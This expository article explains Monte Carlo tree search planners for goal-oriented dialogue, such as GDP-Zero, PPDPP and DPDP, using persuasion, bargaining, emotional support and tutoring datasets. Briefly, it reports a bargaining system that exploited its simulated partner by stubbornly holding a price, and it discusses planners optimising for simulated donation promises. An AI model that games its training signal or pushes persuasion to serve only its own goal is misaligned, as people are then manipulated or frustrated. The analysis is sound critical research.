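# Monte Carlo tree search for dialogue planning with language models as simulated users

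## Goal-oriented dialogue as a search problem

Dialogue planning is the problem of choosing what a conversational system should do next so that the whole conversation reaches a goal. In goal-oriented dialogue, that goal is a set outcome, such as a donation, an agreed price or a solved problem. Since 2023, researchers have built planners that look ahead, somewhat as a chess program does. A language model proposes moves, writes both sides of the imagined conversation and scores its progress, while an older algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, selects which continuations to explore.

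*Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) includes a conversation that illustrates what a persuader has to plan. One online worker tries to persuade another to give part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. The persuader asks whether the other person cares about children's rights, then names the charity, gives its website and describes violence against children in Syria. The other person asks whether the persuader works for the charity and where the money would come from. The persuader proposes a donation only after these questions, and both agree to give $0.30.

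Each of these moves is a dialogue act, a type of move such as "credibility appeal", "emotion appeal" or "propose a donation" that the speaker can choose before choosing any words. If the persuader used the same acts but proposed the donation second, a stranger would hear a request for money before learning who was asking or why. If the stranger said no, the persuader would have to use every later appeal to overcome that refusal.

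Some evidence supports this. In *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, Yu, Chen and Yu (2023) read a few transcripts of chatbots asking people for donations, and judged that two of the systems had asked at a bad moment in conversations that left the person's intention unchanged. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) ran a better test in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, where people chatted about their problems with two versions of a small dialogue model. One version predicted which support strategy suited the moment, and the other drew strategies at random, in the proportions human supporters use. Over 100 conversations, participants preferred the first version 56 times and the random one 36 times. On skill at comforting, they preferred the first version 47 times and the random one 39 times, a difference that was not statistically significant.

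### The conversation as a decision process

Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert cast dialogue strategy as a Markov decision process in 1997, and most later planners have kept that form. It has five parts:

- The state sₜ is the history so far: every act and utterance up to turn t.
- The action aₜ is the dialogue act that the system chooses next, from a fixed list.
- The transition P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) gives the probability of each possible next state. The system puts the act into words, the other person replies, and the longer history is the new state.
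- The reward r(sₜ, aₜ) is a number for how well the conversation is serving the goal.
- The discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A policy is a rule that picks an act in every state. The best policy maximises the expected total reward,

E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

summed from the first turn until the conversation reaches its goal or hits a turn limit. If the only reward is 1 for a donation and γ is 0.9, a donation at turn 3 is worth 0.73 and the same donation at turn 8 is worth 0.43. A planner with these numbers prefers to get there quickly.

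"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen act. Including the whole dialogue history in the state makes this assumption more plausible, but the history omits what the other person keeps private. A seller does not know the buyer's price limit, and a supporter does not know at first how upset someone is. Two people with the same dialogue history may respond differently to the same act, so the transition is a distribution over possible replies.

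The formulation also assumes one act per turn, but people sometimes combine several. In the charity conversation above, the persuader backs up the charity's credibility and makes an emotional appeal in a single turn. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) reports that 17.7% of supporters' utterances in a widely used set of emotional support conversations combine two or more strategies.

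### Monte Carlo tree search

Choosing one of ten persuasion strategies at each of ten turns gives ten billion possible sequences, not counting the different ways to word each turn. Monte Carlo tree search tries only a small fraction of them. It grows a tree whose root is the current state and whose branches are possible acts. For each act a in each state s, it records N(s, a), the number of times it has tried the act, and Q(s, a), the average value of what followed. The search repeats four steps to build this tree and update these values.

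1. Selection. Starting at the root, the search follows the act with the highest score at each node until it reaches a node it has not yet opened up. A common scoring rule is Q(s, a) + c · √(Σ N) / (1 + N(s, a)), where Σ N counts all the tries at that node. The first term favours acts that have done well, the second favours acts the search has neglected, and the constant c sets the balance. Many versions also multiply the second term by a prior, the planner's initial probability for each act before any simulation.
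2. Expansion. The search adds a branch for each act available at the new node.
3. Evaluation. It estimates how promising the new position is. The classic way is a rollout, one simulated continuation played to the end. A trained function that guesses the value directly can take its place.
4. Backpropagation. The search carries the resulting value v back up the path it took. For every act on that path it adds 1 to N and moves Q towards v by (v − Q) / N.

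In an invented example, values run from −1 (a firm refusal) to 1 (a donation), and c = 1. After ten simulations, the search has tried "emotion appeal" seven times, with an average value of 0.5, and "propose a donation" three times, with an average of 0.4. Their scores are 0.5 + 3.16/8 = 0.90 and 0.4 + 3.16/4 = 1.19, so the search tries the proposal again although its average is lower. If the simulated person balks and the resulting value is −0.4, the proposal's average drops to 0.2. Its next score is 0.86, while the emotion appeal's is 0.91, so the search switches back to the emotion appeal.

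After the last simulation, the planner usually chooses the dialogue act with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average value. A high average can come from a single lucky simulation, but the search visits an act many times only if its estimated value stays high.

Monte Carlo tree search became well known through Go, where the rules determine the position that follows each move. In a conversation, the next state also depends on how the other person replies, which the planner can't know in advance. To look ahead, the planner needs a model that replies as that person would, and the quality of the search depends on how well the model does this.

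### Four sets of recorded conversations

Most of this research uses four dialogue datasets, all made by paying crowdworkers to chat with each other by text or to play a role. The datasets differ considerably in how much the participants had at stake.

PersuasionForGood, the dataset behind the charity example, contains conversations whose participants could donate real money. Wang and colleagues randomly assigned the roles of persuader and persuadee. Persuaders received tips on strategy, while persuadees knew only that they would discuss a charity. Afterwards, each participant privately chose how much to donate, up to their full payment for the task. About 54% of persuadees and 42% of persuaders donated. The researchers labelled 300 of the conversations sentence by sentence, using ten persuasion strategies and various other dialogue acts.

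In these conversations, people's promises were a poor predictor of their donations. Among persuadees who agreed to donate, Wang and colleagues report that 88 gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had promised. They put the group at 236 people, but their percentages for these two counts (43% and 11%) imply a base closer to 200. With either base, more than a third of those who promised to donate gave nothing, and a planner that stops at "yes, I'll donate" would count them all as successes.

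The negotiations in CraigslistBargain, by comparison, are role-played. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) took 1,402 real advertisements from the classifieds site Craigslist and had workers play buyer and seller. Both saw the listing price, and the buyer also received a private target of 50%, 70% or 90% of that price. The two chatted freely until one accepted the other's offer or quit. In one conversation, about a ten-year-old television listed at $275, the buyer's target is $192. The buyer opens at $150, the seller counters with $245 and free delivery, and they settle on $225 including delivery.

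ESConv is a dataset of emotional support conversations between a help-seeker and a supporter. Liu and colleagues trained the supporters with a tutorial that only 425 of 5,449 applicants passed, and taught them to explore the problem, comfort the person and then suggest action. Three quarters of the conversations concerned something the help-seeker was going through at the time, such as depression, a job crisis or a break-up. Help-seekers' average rating of the intensity of their distress fell from 4.04 out of 5 before the chat to 2.14 after it. This drop overstates how much the supporters helped, because Liu and colleagues kept mostly conversations in which distress had fallen by at least a point.

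The supporters in ESConv were trained peers, not counsellors, so a planner that chooses among the dataset's eight labelled strategies is choosing among the moves of a trained peer. One of these strategies is self-disclosure, which is common in peer support, but *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) points out that professional norms discourage it.

In the tutoring dataset CIMA (Stasaski, Kao and Hearst, 2020), tutors and students never talk to each other live. Crowdworkers who knew no Italian played students and translated short English phrases, such as "in front of the blue tree", into Italian. Other workers played tutors and were given the vocabulary and grammar rules. The software showed each student a stored tutor reply, and three different tutors later wrote new replies to each student turn. Tutors labelled their replies as hints, questions, corrections, confirmations or "other".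 *Opportunities and Challenges in Neural Dialog Tutoring* (2023) reprints an exchange in which a student offers a half-English guess and the tutor reminds them that Italian adjectives follow the noun.

| Dataset | Size | Average length | Whose goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersuasionForGood | 1,017 conversations | 10.4 turns | The persuader's |
| CraigslistBargain | 6,682 conversations | 9.2 turns | Opposed |
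| ESConv | 1,053 conversations in 2021; 1,300 in the version planners use | 29.8 utterances (2021 version) | Shared |
| CIMA (prepositional phrases) | 391 exercises, 2,880 tutor replies | 3.7 turns per exercise | Shared |

Planners use only part of CIMA. *Planning Like Human* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2024) divides it into 1,135 cases, and *Automated Classification of Tutors' Dialogue Acts Using Generative AI* (2025) reports the same number of labelled tutor replies in the prepositional-phrase part. Each case is probably a single tutor reply with the exchange leading up to it, which would fit the remark in *Planning Like Human* that its training data consist of snippets.

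The last column of the table matters most for what follows. He, Liao and colleagues class ESConv and CIMA as collaborative, since a distressed person wants to feel better and a student wants to get the phrase right. If the system reaches its goal, the other person also gets what they wanted, provided success is measured accurately. In CraigslistBargain, the seller loses every dollar the buyer saves. In PersuasionForGood, only the persuader starts with a goal. The persuadee has no opposing aim and may be glad to give, but the score measures only whether the persuader succeeds.

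### Success rate, turns and price

Researchers mostly report three numbers, including the success rate, which is the share of conversations that reach the goal within the turn limit, and the average number of turns a conversation takes to end. Fewer turns are considered better, which makes more sense for translating a phrase than for supporting someone who has lost a job. The human emotional support conversations in ESConv lasted 22.6 minutes on average.

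Bargaining needs a third number, because a buyer can always "succeed" by paying the full price. The sale-to-list ratio is the buyer's share of the gap between the two sides' target prices:

(seller's target − deal price) / (seller's target − buyer's target).

If the seller's target is $100, the buyer's target is $70 and they agree on $85, the buyer has won $15 of the $30 gap, a ratio of 0.5. For the television, the ratio is 50/83, or 0.60, with the listing price as the seller's target. A conversation that ends without a deal scores 0, the same as a deal at the seller's target. An average of 0.3 can therefore mean that every negotiation scored 0.3, or that half ended without a deal and the other half scored 0.6.

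The test sets are also small. He, Liao and colleagues test on 130 cases from ESConv, 113 from CIMA and 188 from CraigslistBargain, so a different outcome in one conversation changes the success rate by between half a percentage point and one percentage point.

### Planning before language models

Dialogue researchers needed simulated users long before large language models, because a system that learns by trial and error needs far more conversations than anyone can pay people to have. For tasks like booking a restaurant, they wrote agenda-based user simulators. The simulated customer has a goal, such as a cheap Italian restaurant on Friday, and a stack of things still to say, and hand-written rules determine what it says next. This works when the customer's aims can be listed as fields on a form, but no one has written such rules to simulate a person being persuaded to donate.

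Simulators learned from data came next. In "Deal or No Deal", Lewis and colleagues (2017) had pairs of people divide books, hats and balls that were worth different amounts to each person, and trained a neural network on the resulting 5,808 conversations. At its turn, the system could draft several replies, simulate the rest of the negotiation after each one and send the reply with the best average result, thus using rollouts without a search tree. The group also trained the system by having it negotiate against a copy of itself. He, Chen and colleagues note that optimising for the outcome in this way tended to make the language ungrammatical.

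He, Chen and colleagues avoided most of that by planning over dialogue acts and leaving the wording to a separate component, but they ran into a different problem. They trained a bargaining system against a simulated partner that had learned from human conversations. The partner tended to agree after a few rounds of insistence, so the system learned to name a price and stick to it. Real people found this infuriating and reached a deal with the system in 22% of conversations, compared with 84% for a version trained only to imitate human bargaining. The planner had exploited a weakness in the simulator, and they discovered this only because they tested the system with people.

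Researchers began applying tree search to dialogue at about the same time as user simulators improved. Yu and colleagues describe two examples from 2020. Jang, Lee and Kim used Monte Carlo tree search to train a neural network that picks the system's moves, and Sihan Wang and colleagues trained several networks to simulate the user and estimate the value of a position in the dialogue. Both approaches depend heavily on the quality of their training data. A simulator trained on noisy conversations gives a slightly wrong reply, the next reply builds on it, and the error grows with every turn the search looks ahead.

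Good data for this purpose are scarce. Someone has to label the dialogue acts, and the labels record what people did, which may not be what works. In PersuasionForGood, only one of the ten strategies, explaining how to donate, was associated with significantly more donations overall. Wang and colleagues suggest that the causation may be reversed, since people who already intend to donate ask how. Yu and colleagues trained models on the same conversations to predict a human persuader's next act and reached at most 18–25% accuracy. Even when predicting only whether the persuader would propose a donation next, the models were right just 74% of the time. The low accuracy may be due less to the models than to persuaders, who differ in what they do at the same point in a conversation.

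Prompting a language model appeared to remove much of the work of labelling conversations and training a simulator. A researcher could describe the charity, include one sample conversation and ask the model to reply as the person being persuaded. In 2023 Yu and colleagues built a planner, GDP-Zero, entirely from such prompts. The approach needs no training data for the task and can be used once someone has written the list of acts. It does not by itself prevent what happened to the bargaining system, because a language model that gives in more easily than people do would mislead the search in the same way.

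## How one language model plays every role in the search

Each time the person replies, GDP-Zero builds a search tree from the conversation so far, chooses a dialogue act and sends one message. Yu and colleagues used a single language model, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI offered in April 2023, for every task inside the tree, with a different prompt for each. Researchers have since built on this search or used it as a baseline.

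The planner chooses among seven acts. Some of the ten persuasion strategies in PersuasionForGood make little sense for a chatbot, which has no personal stories to tell and no money to pledge. Yu and colleagues kept four: logical appeal, emotion appeal, credibility appeal, and asking what the person knows or thinks about the charity. They added greeting, proposing a donation, and "other", which covers any message without a persuasive strategy. No act stands for accepting a refusal, so after a firm refusal the planner can only try another appeal, propose a donation again, or fall back on "other".

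### The four prompts

All four prompts contain the same sample conversation, which Yu and colleagues reformat to suit each role. In it, a persuadee who has never heard of Save the Children worries about where the money goes, hears an emotional appeal and agrees to give a dollar.

**The system's messages.** Before each of the persuader's turns, a sentence in the prompt describes the act, such as "The Persuader uses an emotion appeal to convince the Persuadee." The last of these sentences describes the act being tried, and the model writes a message to match, though the message doesn't always carry out the act. In one conversation that Yu and colleagues print, where ChatGPT chose the acts without any search, the planned act was a donation proposal. The message gave the number of children the charity had helped and said that a donation could make a difference, but it never asked for one. If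 this happens inside the tree, the search credits the proposal with the effect of a different act.

**The simulated user.** GDP-Zero swaps the roles and tells the model that it is the persuadee and "may or may not want to donate". The model must begin each reply with one of five labels: no donation, negative reaction, neutral, positive reaction or donate. It therefore chooses an attitude before writing the rest of the reply. For consistency, ChatGPT also labels what the real person has said so far. The prompt contains no persona, so the model's only information about this person is what they have typed. The prompt's only example of a persuadee is someone who agrees after raising one worry. Yu and colleagues report no test with a different sample conversation, so it is unclear how much this one biases simulated users towards agreeing.

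**The prior.** Here the model plays the persuader again and has to name an act before writing anything. GDP-Zero samples this choice 15 times at temperature 1.0, a setting at which the model draws from its own unaltered probabilities. It then adds one to each act's count, so that no act ends up with a probability of zero:

P(a | s) = (times the model chose a + 1) / (15 + 7).

With only 15 samples, adding one to each act's count changes the probabilities substantially. An act that never appears in the samples still gets a probability of 1/22, or 4.5%, and an act that appears in all 15 gets only 16/22, or 73%.

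Yu and colleagues' printed example of this step contains an error. The model chose "logical appeal" 12 times and "emotion appeal" 3 times, which should give probabilities of 13/22 = 0.59 and 4/22 = 0.18. The printed values are 0.43 and 0.13, with 0.03 for each of the other acts. These values are consistent with dividing by 30 instead of 22, and they add up to only 0.71. If the software made the same mistake, the acts would still rank in the same order, but the search would explore about a quarter less than intended.

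GDP-Zero uses the language model as a critic to score each state. It appends the persuader message "Would you be interested in donating to Save the Children?" and samples the persuadee's answer ten times at temperature 1.1. It scores each answer only by its label: −1 for "no donation", −0.5 for a negative reaction, 0 for neutral, 0.5 for a positive reaction and 1 for a donation. The average is the state's value v. In the printed example, six neutral answers, three positive ones and one donation give (6 × 0 + 3 × 0.5 + 1) / 10 = 0.25.

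Yu and colleagues describe this value, v, as a probability of success, but it can be higher when fewer people donate. Ten positive reactions with no donation score 0.5, while four donations and six neutral answers score 0.4. A planner that maximises v will therefore choose the conversation with no donations over the one in which four people in ten donate.

The critic uses the simulated user's prompt with one question added at the end, so its scores aren't an independent check on the simulation. If the model's persuadees are more agreeable than real people, they'll be too agreeable both in the imagined conversation and when the critic scores it, and nothing in the tree can reveal the error.

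### Growing the tree

Each node of the tree stands for a sequence of acts, such as "emotion appeal, then propose a donation". For each act that could follow, the node stores a visit count N, an average value Q and a prior. It also caches up to k imagined conversations in which the system performed that sequence. The root holds only the real conversation so far.

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the search follows the act with the highest score,

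   Q(s, a) + c · P(a | s) · √(Σ N) / (1 + N(s, a)),

   with c = 1. At each node it enters, it checks the cache. If the cache holds fewer than k conversations, the model writes a new exchange, one message from the system and one reply. If the cache is full, the search draws one of the stored conversations at random.
2. **Expansion.** At a node that the search has not opened before, the model supplies a prior over the seven acts. Each act starts with N = 0 and an average value of Q₀, which Yu and colleagues set to 0, 0.25 or 0.5.
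3. **Evaluation.** The critic scores the imagined conversation as it stands. GDP-Zero does not play it out to the end.
4. **Backpropagation.** GDP-Zero updates N and Q along the path with the usual running average.

The first value an act receives replaces Q₀, because N is then 1. Q₀ therefore affects only untried acts, and a higher Q₀ makes the search more likely to try them. The update has no discount factor, although Yu and colleagues include one when they define the decision process. A promising state four exchanges away counts as much as one a single exchange away, so the search has no built-in bias toward shorter conversations.

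The selection formula in the paper leaves out P(a | s), even though the algorithm computes a prior at every new node. Yu and colleagues almost certainly meant the version above, which is the standard one from the family of rules they cite. Without the prior, an untried act would score √(Σ N), and an act tried once would score v + √(Σ N) / 2. Unless an early value was very high, the search would try all seven acts, even a greeting after the user had already been greeted, before it tried any act twice. That would use up most of its ten simulations, and the 15 samples at each node would serve no purpose.

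Indirect evidence also suggests that the prior affects the search. He, Liao and colleagues built their planner's search with GDP-Zero's code. On the tutoring dataset CIMA, the planner reached the goal in 97% of simulated conversations when a trained model supplied the prior, but in only 77% when every act started with the same probability. The prior could hardly make that difference if the search didn't use it, though they may have changed the code before using it.

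After the last simulation, GDP-Zero picks the act with the most visits at the root. It then needs words, and it already has up to k messages for that act in the cache. For each cached conversation h, it has kept a running average of the values from the simulations that passed through it:

v_h ← (v_h · N_h + v) / (N_h + 1).

GDP-Zero sends the system's message from the conversation with the highest average value, a step Yu and colleagues call response selection. This saves a call to the model and gives the planner some influence over wording as well as acts. However, each cached conversation also includes the simulated person's reply, so a message can score highly either because it was well worded or because the model happened to generate an unusually warm reply. The real person may not respond the same way.

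### Why the nodes hold acts and not words

Go programs use closed-loop search, in which each node is one exact position, and some earlier dialogue planners did the same. In those planners, the node for "emotion appeal" contains one particular message and reply, and every node below it continues from those words.

In a hypothetical example, nine people in ten would respond kindly to an emotional appeal, giving a value of 0.4, and one in ten would be offended, giving a value of −0.6. The appeal is worth 0.3 on average. A closed-loop search draws one reply and keeps it. One time in ten, that reply is the offended one, and every later simulation that begins with an emotional appeal then explores how to talk to an offended person. Running more simulations doesn't help, since they all start from the same unlikely reply. Yu and colleagues give this as their reason for avoiding closed-loop search.

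GDP-Zero uses open-loop search, which researchers had earlier applied to video games. Each node represents only a sequence of dialogue acts, so the model can write a new exchange on each visit, and the average then covers several possible replies. If the search gave three independent replies equal weight, the standard deviation of its estimate in this example would fall from 0.30 to 0.17, and the chance that all three simulated users are offended would be one in a thousand.

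The cache size k sets how many versions of each exchange the model may write. With k = 1, it writes each exchange once and reuses it, which brings back the closed-loop problem. With a very large k, it writes a new exchange at every step of every simulation, so the person waits longer for an answer. Yu and colleagues used k = 3 for most of their experiments. With ten simulations, planning took more than twice as long at k = 3 as at k = 1.

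The cache protects less well against an unlucky first sample. The model writes a second version only if the search returns to the act, and a bad first value makes that less likely. With few simulations, one offended reply may be enough to rule out an act before the model writes a friendlier one.

Open-loop search has a weakness that matters particularly for conversation. It rates a fixed sequence of acts, averaged over whatever the person says in between. For example, half of all people might distrust charities, while the other half have simply never heard of this one. A credibility appeal is worth 0.6 with the first half and 0 with the second, and an emotional appeal is the reverse. The best plan is to ask what the person thinks and then choose the appeal that fits, which is worth 0.6. Open-loop search rates asking followed by either appeal at only 0.3, so it undervalues the question by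 half.

Two features of GDP-Zero reduce this problem. The model sees the imagined reply when it writes each message, so it can at least tailor a credibility appeal to a trusting person. The planner also searches again after every real reply, so it can change the second act in its plan. Even so, the search undervalues questions whose answers would change its next act, and such questions are a large part of good persuasion and support.

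### A worked example

This example applies the rules above to invented numbers, with ten simulations, k = 3, c = 1 and Q₀ = 0. If scores are equal, the search chooses the act with the highest prior. A persuadee has just said that she gives to a local food bank and knows little about Save the Children.

The first simulation expands the root. When prompted 15 times for the next act, the model outputs "emotion appeal" 8 times, "logical appeal" 5 times and "propose a donation" twice. Adding one to every count gives these acts priors of 9/22 = 0.41, 6/22 = 0.27 and 3/22 = 0.14, and each of the other four acts a prior of 1/22 = 0.05. The critic also scores the root, but the search doesn't use this value because no act in the tree leads to the root.

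In the second simulation every act scores 0, so the search takes the emotional appeal. The model writes a message about children in a war zone and a reply to it. The critic's ten answers are two donations, three positive reactions, four neutral ones and one negative one:

v = (2 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0 − 1 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.30.

In the third simulation, the emotional appeal scores 0.30 + 0.41 × 1/2 = 0.50, against 0.27 for the logical appeal, so the search selects it again. Because the cache has room, the model writes a second version of the appeal. It then writes a second exchange, in which the system proposes a donation and the simulated woman says she would rather keep giving locally. The value is −0.10, which lowers the average for the emotional appeal to 0.10.

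The table shows the scores at the root before each simulation and what followed.

| Simulation | Emotion appeal | Logical appeal | Propose a donation | Act tried | v | New average of that act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Emotion appeal | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.14 | Emotion appeal | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.19 | Logical appeal | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.24 | Logical appeal | 0.35 | 0.40 |
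| 6 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.27 | Logical appeal | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Logical appeal | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.33 | Emotion appeal | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.36 | Logical appeal | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.39 | Propose a donation | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The search visits the logical appeal five times, the emotional appeal three times and the proposal once. GDP-Zero chooses the logical appeal, although the model alone would most often have chosen the emotional one. The search doesn't try the other four acts because their scores never rise above 0.13.

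The proposal ends with the highest average, 0.50, but from a single simulation. An eleventh simulation would have tried it again, since its score is now 0.70. Even then, it would have needed at least five more visits to overtake the logical appeal. Choosing by visits also means that a move tried late cannot win, however good it is.

GDP-Zero still has to choose the wording. The model wrote three versions of the logical appeal, in simulations 4, 5 and 6, and simulations 7 and 9 reused versions from the cache. Suppose simulation 7 reused the first version and simulation 9 the second. The first version then averages (0.45 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.20, and the second averages (0.35 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.225. The third scored 0.25 in its only simulated conversation, so GDP-Zero sends that version.

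Running the same search again could well produce a different act, because the margins are narrow compared with the noise. Ten answers like those in the second simulation have a standard error of about 0.15, so the critic could easily have returned 0.15 or 0.45 for the same state. If the other evaluations are about as noisy, the gap between the two appeals (0.22 against 0.05) is roughly one and a half standard errors, and that leaves out the variation between imagined exchanges.

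### What one decision costs

Every simulation opens one new node, which takes 15 completions (separate pieces of text sampled from the model) for the prior and 10 for the critic. Ten simulations therefore need 250 completions, not counting those that generate the simulated conversation.

Each exchange takes two additional completions. The first simulation generates no exchanges. Each of the other nine enters one new node and must generate at least one exchange, so the minimum is 18 completions. A simulation that passes through older nodes may also add an exchange at each node whose cache is not yet full. The maximum occurs when all nine simulations follow a single line, each going one act deeper than the last. With k = 3, the seven nodes nearest the root then get three exchanges each, the eighth gets two and the ninth gets one, for a total of 24 exchanges, or 48 completions.

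| Work for one decision (ten simulations, k = 3) | Completions | Calls, if one call returns all samples for a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Priors | 150 | 10 |
| Critic | 100 | 10 |
| Simulated exchanges | 18–48 | 18–48 |
| Total | 268–298 | 38–68 |

A persuader thus needs almost 3,000 completions to talk for ten turns. Asking the model directly for a reply takes one completion per turn. For their comparison with plain ChatGPT, Yu and colleagues used 16 per turn, 15 to suggest acts and one to write a message for the most frequent act.

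He, Liao and colleagues give a much lower figure for their own planner, up to 30 calls per decision. They count three calls for each of ten simulations: one for the system's message, one for the user's reply and one for the critic. Their prior requires no calls because it comes from a small trained model instead of prompting. They also appear to count the critic's ten samples as a single call. If the table also leaves out the priors, GDP-Zero needs between 28 and 58 calls. The lower end agrees with the figure from He, Liao and colleagues, which counts one new exchange per simulation. That is exact when k = 1, but when k = 3 the true number of calls can be nearly twice as high.

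They also count three calls per turn for acting without any search. Two of these are for the simulated user and the critic used in the test. With a real person, a planner that skips the search needs only the call that writes the message.

The number of completions predicts the cost of a search reasonably well, but not how long it takes. Raising k from 1 to 3 adds at most 30 completions to 268, yet it more than doubled the planning time. This is probably because the model has to write each message before the reply to it, whereas the labels for a prior or a score are short and can be generated in parallel. In the demonstration in jasonyux's *GDP-Zero*, the public code repository for the method, ten simulations took 32 seconds for one reply and 37 for the next. Yu and colleagues limited the search to seven acts and ten simulations to keep planning time down. They suggest shortening it by running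 parts of the search in parallel or keeping useful branches from one turn to the next.

### What the method assumes

GDP-Zero needs a short list of acts. Nine tries at the root are barely enough to cover seven acts. For booking tasks, where an act might be "recommend a hotel and give its name and price", Yu and colleagues expect the number of combinations to make the search very inefficient, and they suggest separate trees for broad and detailed choices. The prior would also work poorly with a long list. If the model chose the same one of 100 acts in all 15 samples, that act would get a probability of only 16/115, or 14%, and the other 99 would share the rest. A designer would have to take many more samples or smooth the counts less.

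GDP-Zero also needs a goal that the critic can score by asking one question. Donation suits this unusually well because a persuader can ask for money at any point and the answers form a natural scale. Negotiating over a television needs a score that includes the price, and in emotional support, asking whether someone feels better makes little sense when they have only begun to describe a break-up. Even for donations, GDP-Zero searches for the conversation that produces the most simulated promises, and in PersuasionForGood, promises predicted actual donations poorly.

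The search depends most on the assumption that the real person will answer roughly as ChatGPT predicts. More simulations reduce the noise in Q, but they can't correct a bias in the simulated user. If simulated persuadees soften after every emotional appeal and real ones don't, the search will favor emotional appeals more firmly after ten thousand simulations than after ten. The only correction comes from the real person's reply, which becomes part of the history from which the next tree starts. By then the system has already sent the mistaken message, and the next search will again predict the person's reactions with the same model.

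## Later planners that search less, search differently or learn from search

Most later planners change other parts of the method but still prompt a language model to play the other person, so they keep GDP-Zero's largest weakness. Some reduce the computation, since generating almost 300 completions per reply is too slow for a live conversation. Others play imagined conversations to the end instead of scoring them partway through, give the simulated user a personality, or try to keep the system from skipping steps that a task requires.

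### A small model that learns which act to choose

A planner like GDP-Zero has to run new simulations for every new person. In *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (2023), Deng, Zhang and colleagues consider this impractical and move the simulated conversations into training. Their planner, PPDPP, adds a small language model, RoBERTa, which reads the conversation so far and gives each dialogue act a probability. The large model then writes a message for the chosen act, as in GDP-Zero.

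The small model first learns to predict the act that a human supporter, tutor or buyer chose at each point in recorded conversations. It learns people's poor choices along with their good ones, so Deng and colleagues add a second training stage. In this stage, one prompted model speaks for the system and another for the person, using only the background of a recorded case, such as the help-seeker's problem. After each exchange, a critic scores progress by averaging several answers, much as GDP-Zero's does. If the average reaches a threshold, the conversation counts as a success. Otherwise it continues, for at most eight turns.

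The last turn earns the critic's average score, and each unfinished turn before it incurs a penalty of 0.1. Without discounting, a conversation that ends with a score of 1 earns 0.8 in total if it takes three turns and 0.3 if it takes all eight. Training then raises the probability of each act in proportion to the total reward that followed it, or lowers it if that total was negative. The preference for short conversations comes entirely from the penalty, because the discount formula, as printed, shrinks the early penalties instead of the final reward.

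When PPDPP talks with a real person, it needs neither the simulated user nor the critic. Each reply takes one pass through the small model and one call to the large one. The planner still looks ahead in a limited sense, because training rewarded acts for what happened several turns later, but it can't check how this particular person might react before it sends a message. Flaws in the simulated user are also harder to remove, because a developer who finds a better simulator has to retrain PPDPP, whereas GDP-Zero can use the new simulator in its next search.

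### Searching only when two acts are close

DPDP, a planner that He, Liao and colleagues built in 2024, uses a trained RoBERTa model for most turns and tree search when the model's choice is unclear. They call these parts System 1 and System 2, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking.

A simple rule decides between them. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two likeliest acts, DPDP computes the gap

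δ = p₁ − p₂.

If δ exceeds a threshold η, the system uses the most likely act. Otherwise, it runs GDP-Zero's search, with the small model supplying the prior.

A developer chooses the share of turns on which the system should search, and DPDP sets the threshold at the matching percentile of all the gaps it has seen so far. In an invented example, the share is 25% and DPDP has seen nine gaps: 0.04, 0.09, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.40, 0.52, 0.66 and 0.80. The threshold is the 25th percentile, 0.15. A man has just explained that his boss cut his pay to get a bigger bonus. The small model gives "question" a probability of 0.38 and "reflection of feelings" 0.30. The gap is 0.08, which is below the threshold, so the system searches.

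The system then adds that gap to the list, which lowers the 25th percentile to about 0.11. On the next turn, the model gives "providing suggestions" a probability of 0.61 and no other act more than 0.14. The gap is 0.47, so the system makes a suggestion without searching. A gap of 0.12 would have triggered a search on the first of these turns but not on the second, though nothing in the conversation explains the difference. The method also controls only roughly how often the system searches. In bargaining, targets of 25%, 50% and 75% produced searches on 22%, 51% and 60% of turns.

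A small gap is an imperfect sign that a decision needs a search. He, Liao and colleagues point out that a supporter often has several good options, such as offering advice or expressing empathy. The model may then rate two acts almost equally because either would work, and the system runs a full search for a choice that hardly matters. A worse error occurs when training has taught the model to strongly prefer a bad act, because the gap is then large and the system skips the search that could have corrected it.

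If a search takes up to 30 calls and a turn without search takes one, a system that searches on a quarter of its turns averages up to about eight calls per turn. The person talking to the system would mainly notice uneven delays, with most replies arriving quickly and some taking many times longer.

### How search trains the small model

DPDP's small model has two outputs. One gives the probability of each act, and the other, called a Q-network, estimates the total reward that will follow it. He, Liao and colleagues train both in two stages.

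The first stage uses recorded human conversations, as in PPDPP, but weights each human choice by its apparent results. The critic scores every turn in the training data. For emotional support, its possible answers are that the person feels worse (−1), the same (−0.5) or better (0.1), or that the problem is solved (1). The loss is

L = −Σ Q̂(s, a) log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the model's probability for the human's act and Q̂(s, a) is the total discounted reward. A positive total makes the model more likely to choose the act, and a negative total makes it less likely.

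The scores make this method depend heavily on conversation length, so it can drop good human moves along with bad ones. Suppose a supporter opens with a question, and the critic rates the person as feeling the same for ten turns, then better, and then rates the problem as solved. The total is −5 + 0.1 + 1 = −3.9, ignoring the discount factor of 0.999, which hardly changes it. The formula would push the model away from the opening question even though the conversation succeeded. Conversations in ESConv average almost 30 utterances, so this could affect many sound opening moves.

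The tutoring data contain only snippets, which don't show the full reward, so the Q-network estimates the missing part as the value of the best act on the next turn.

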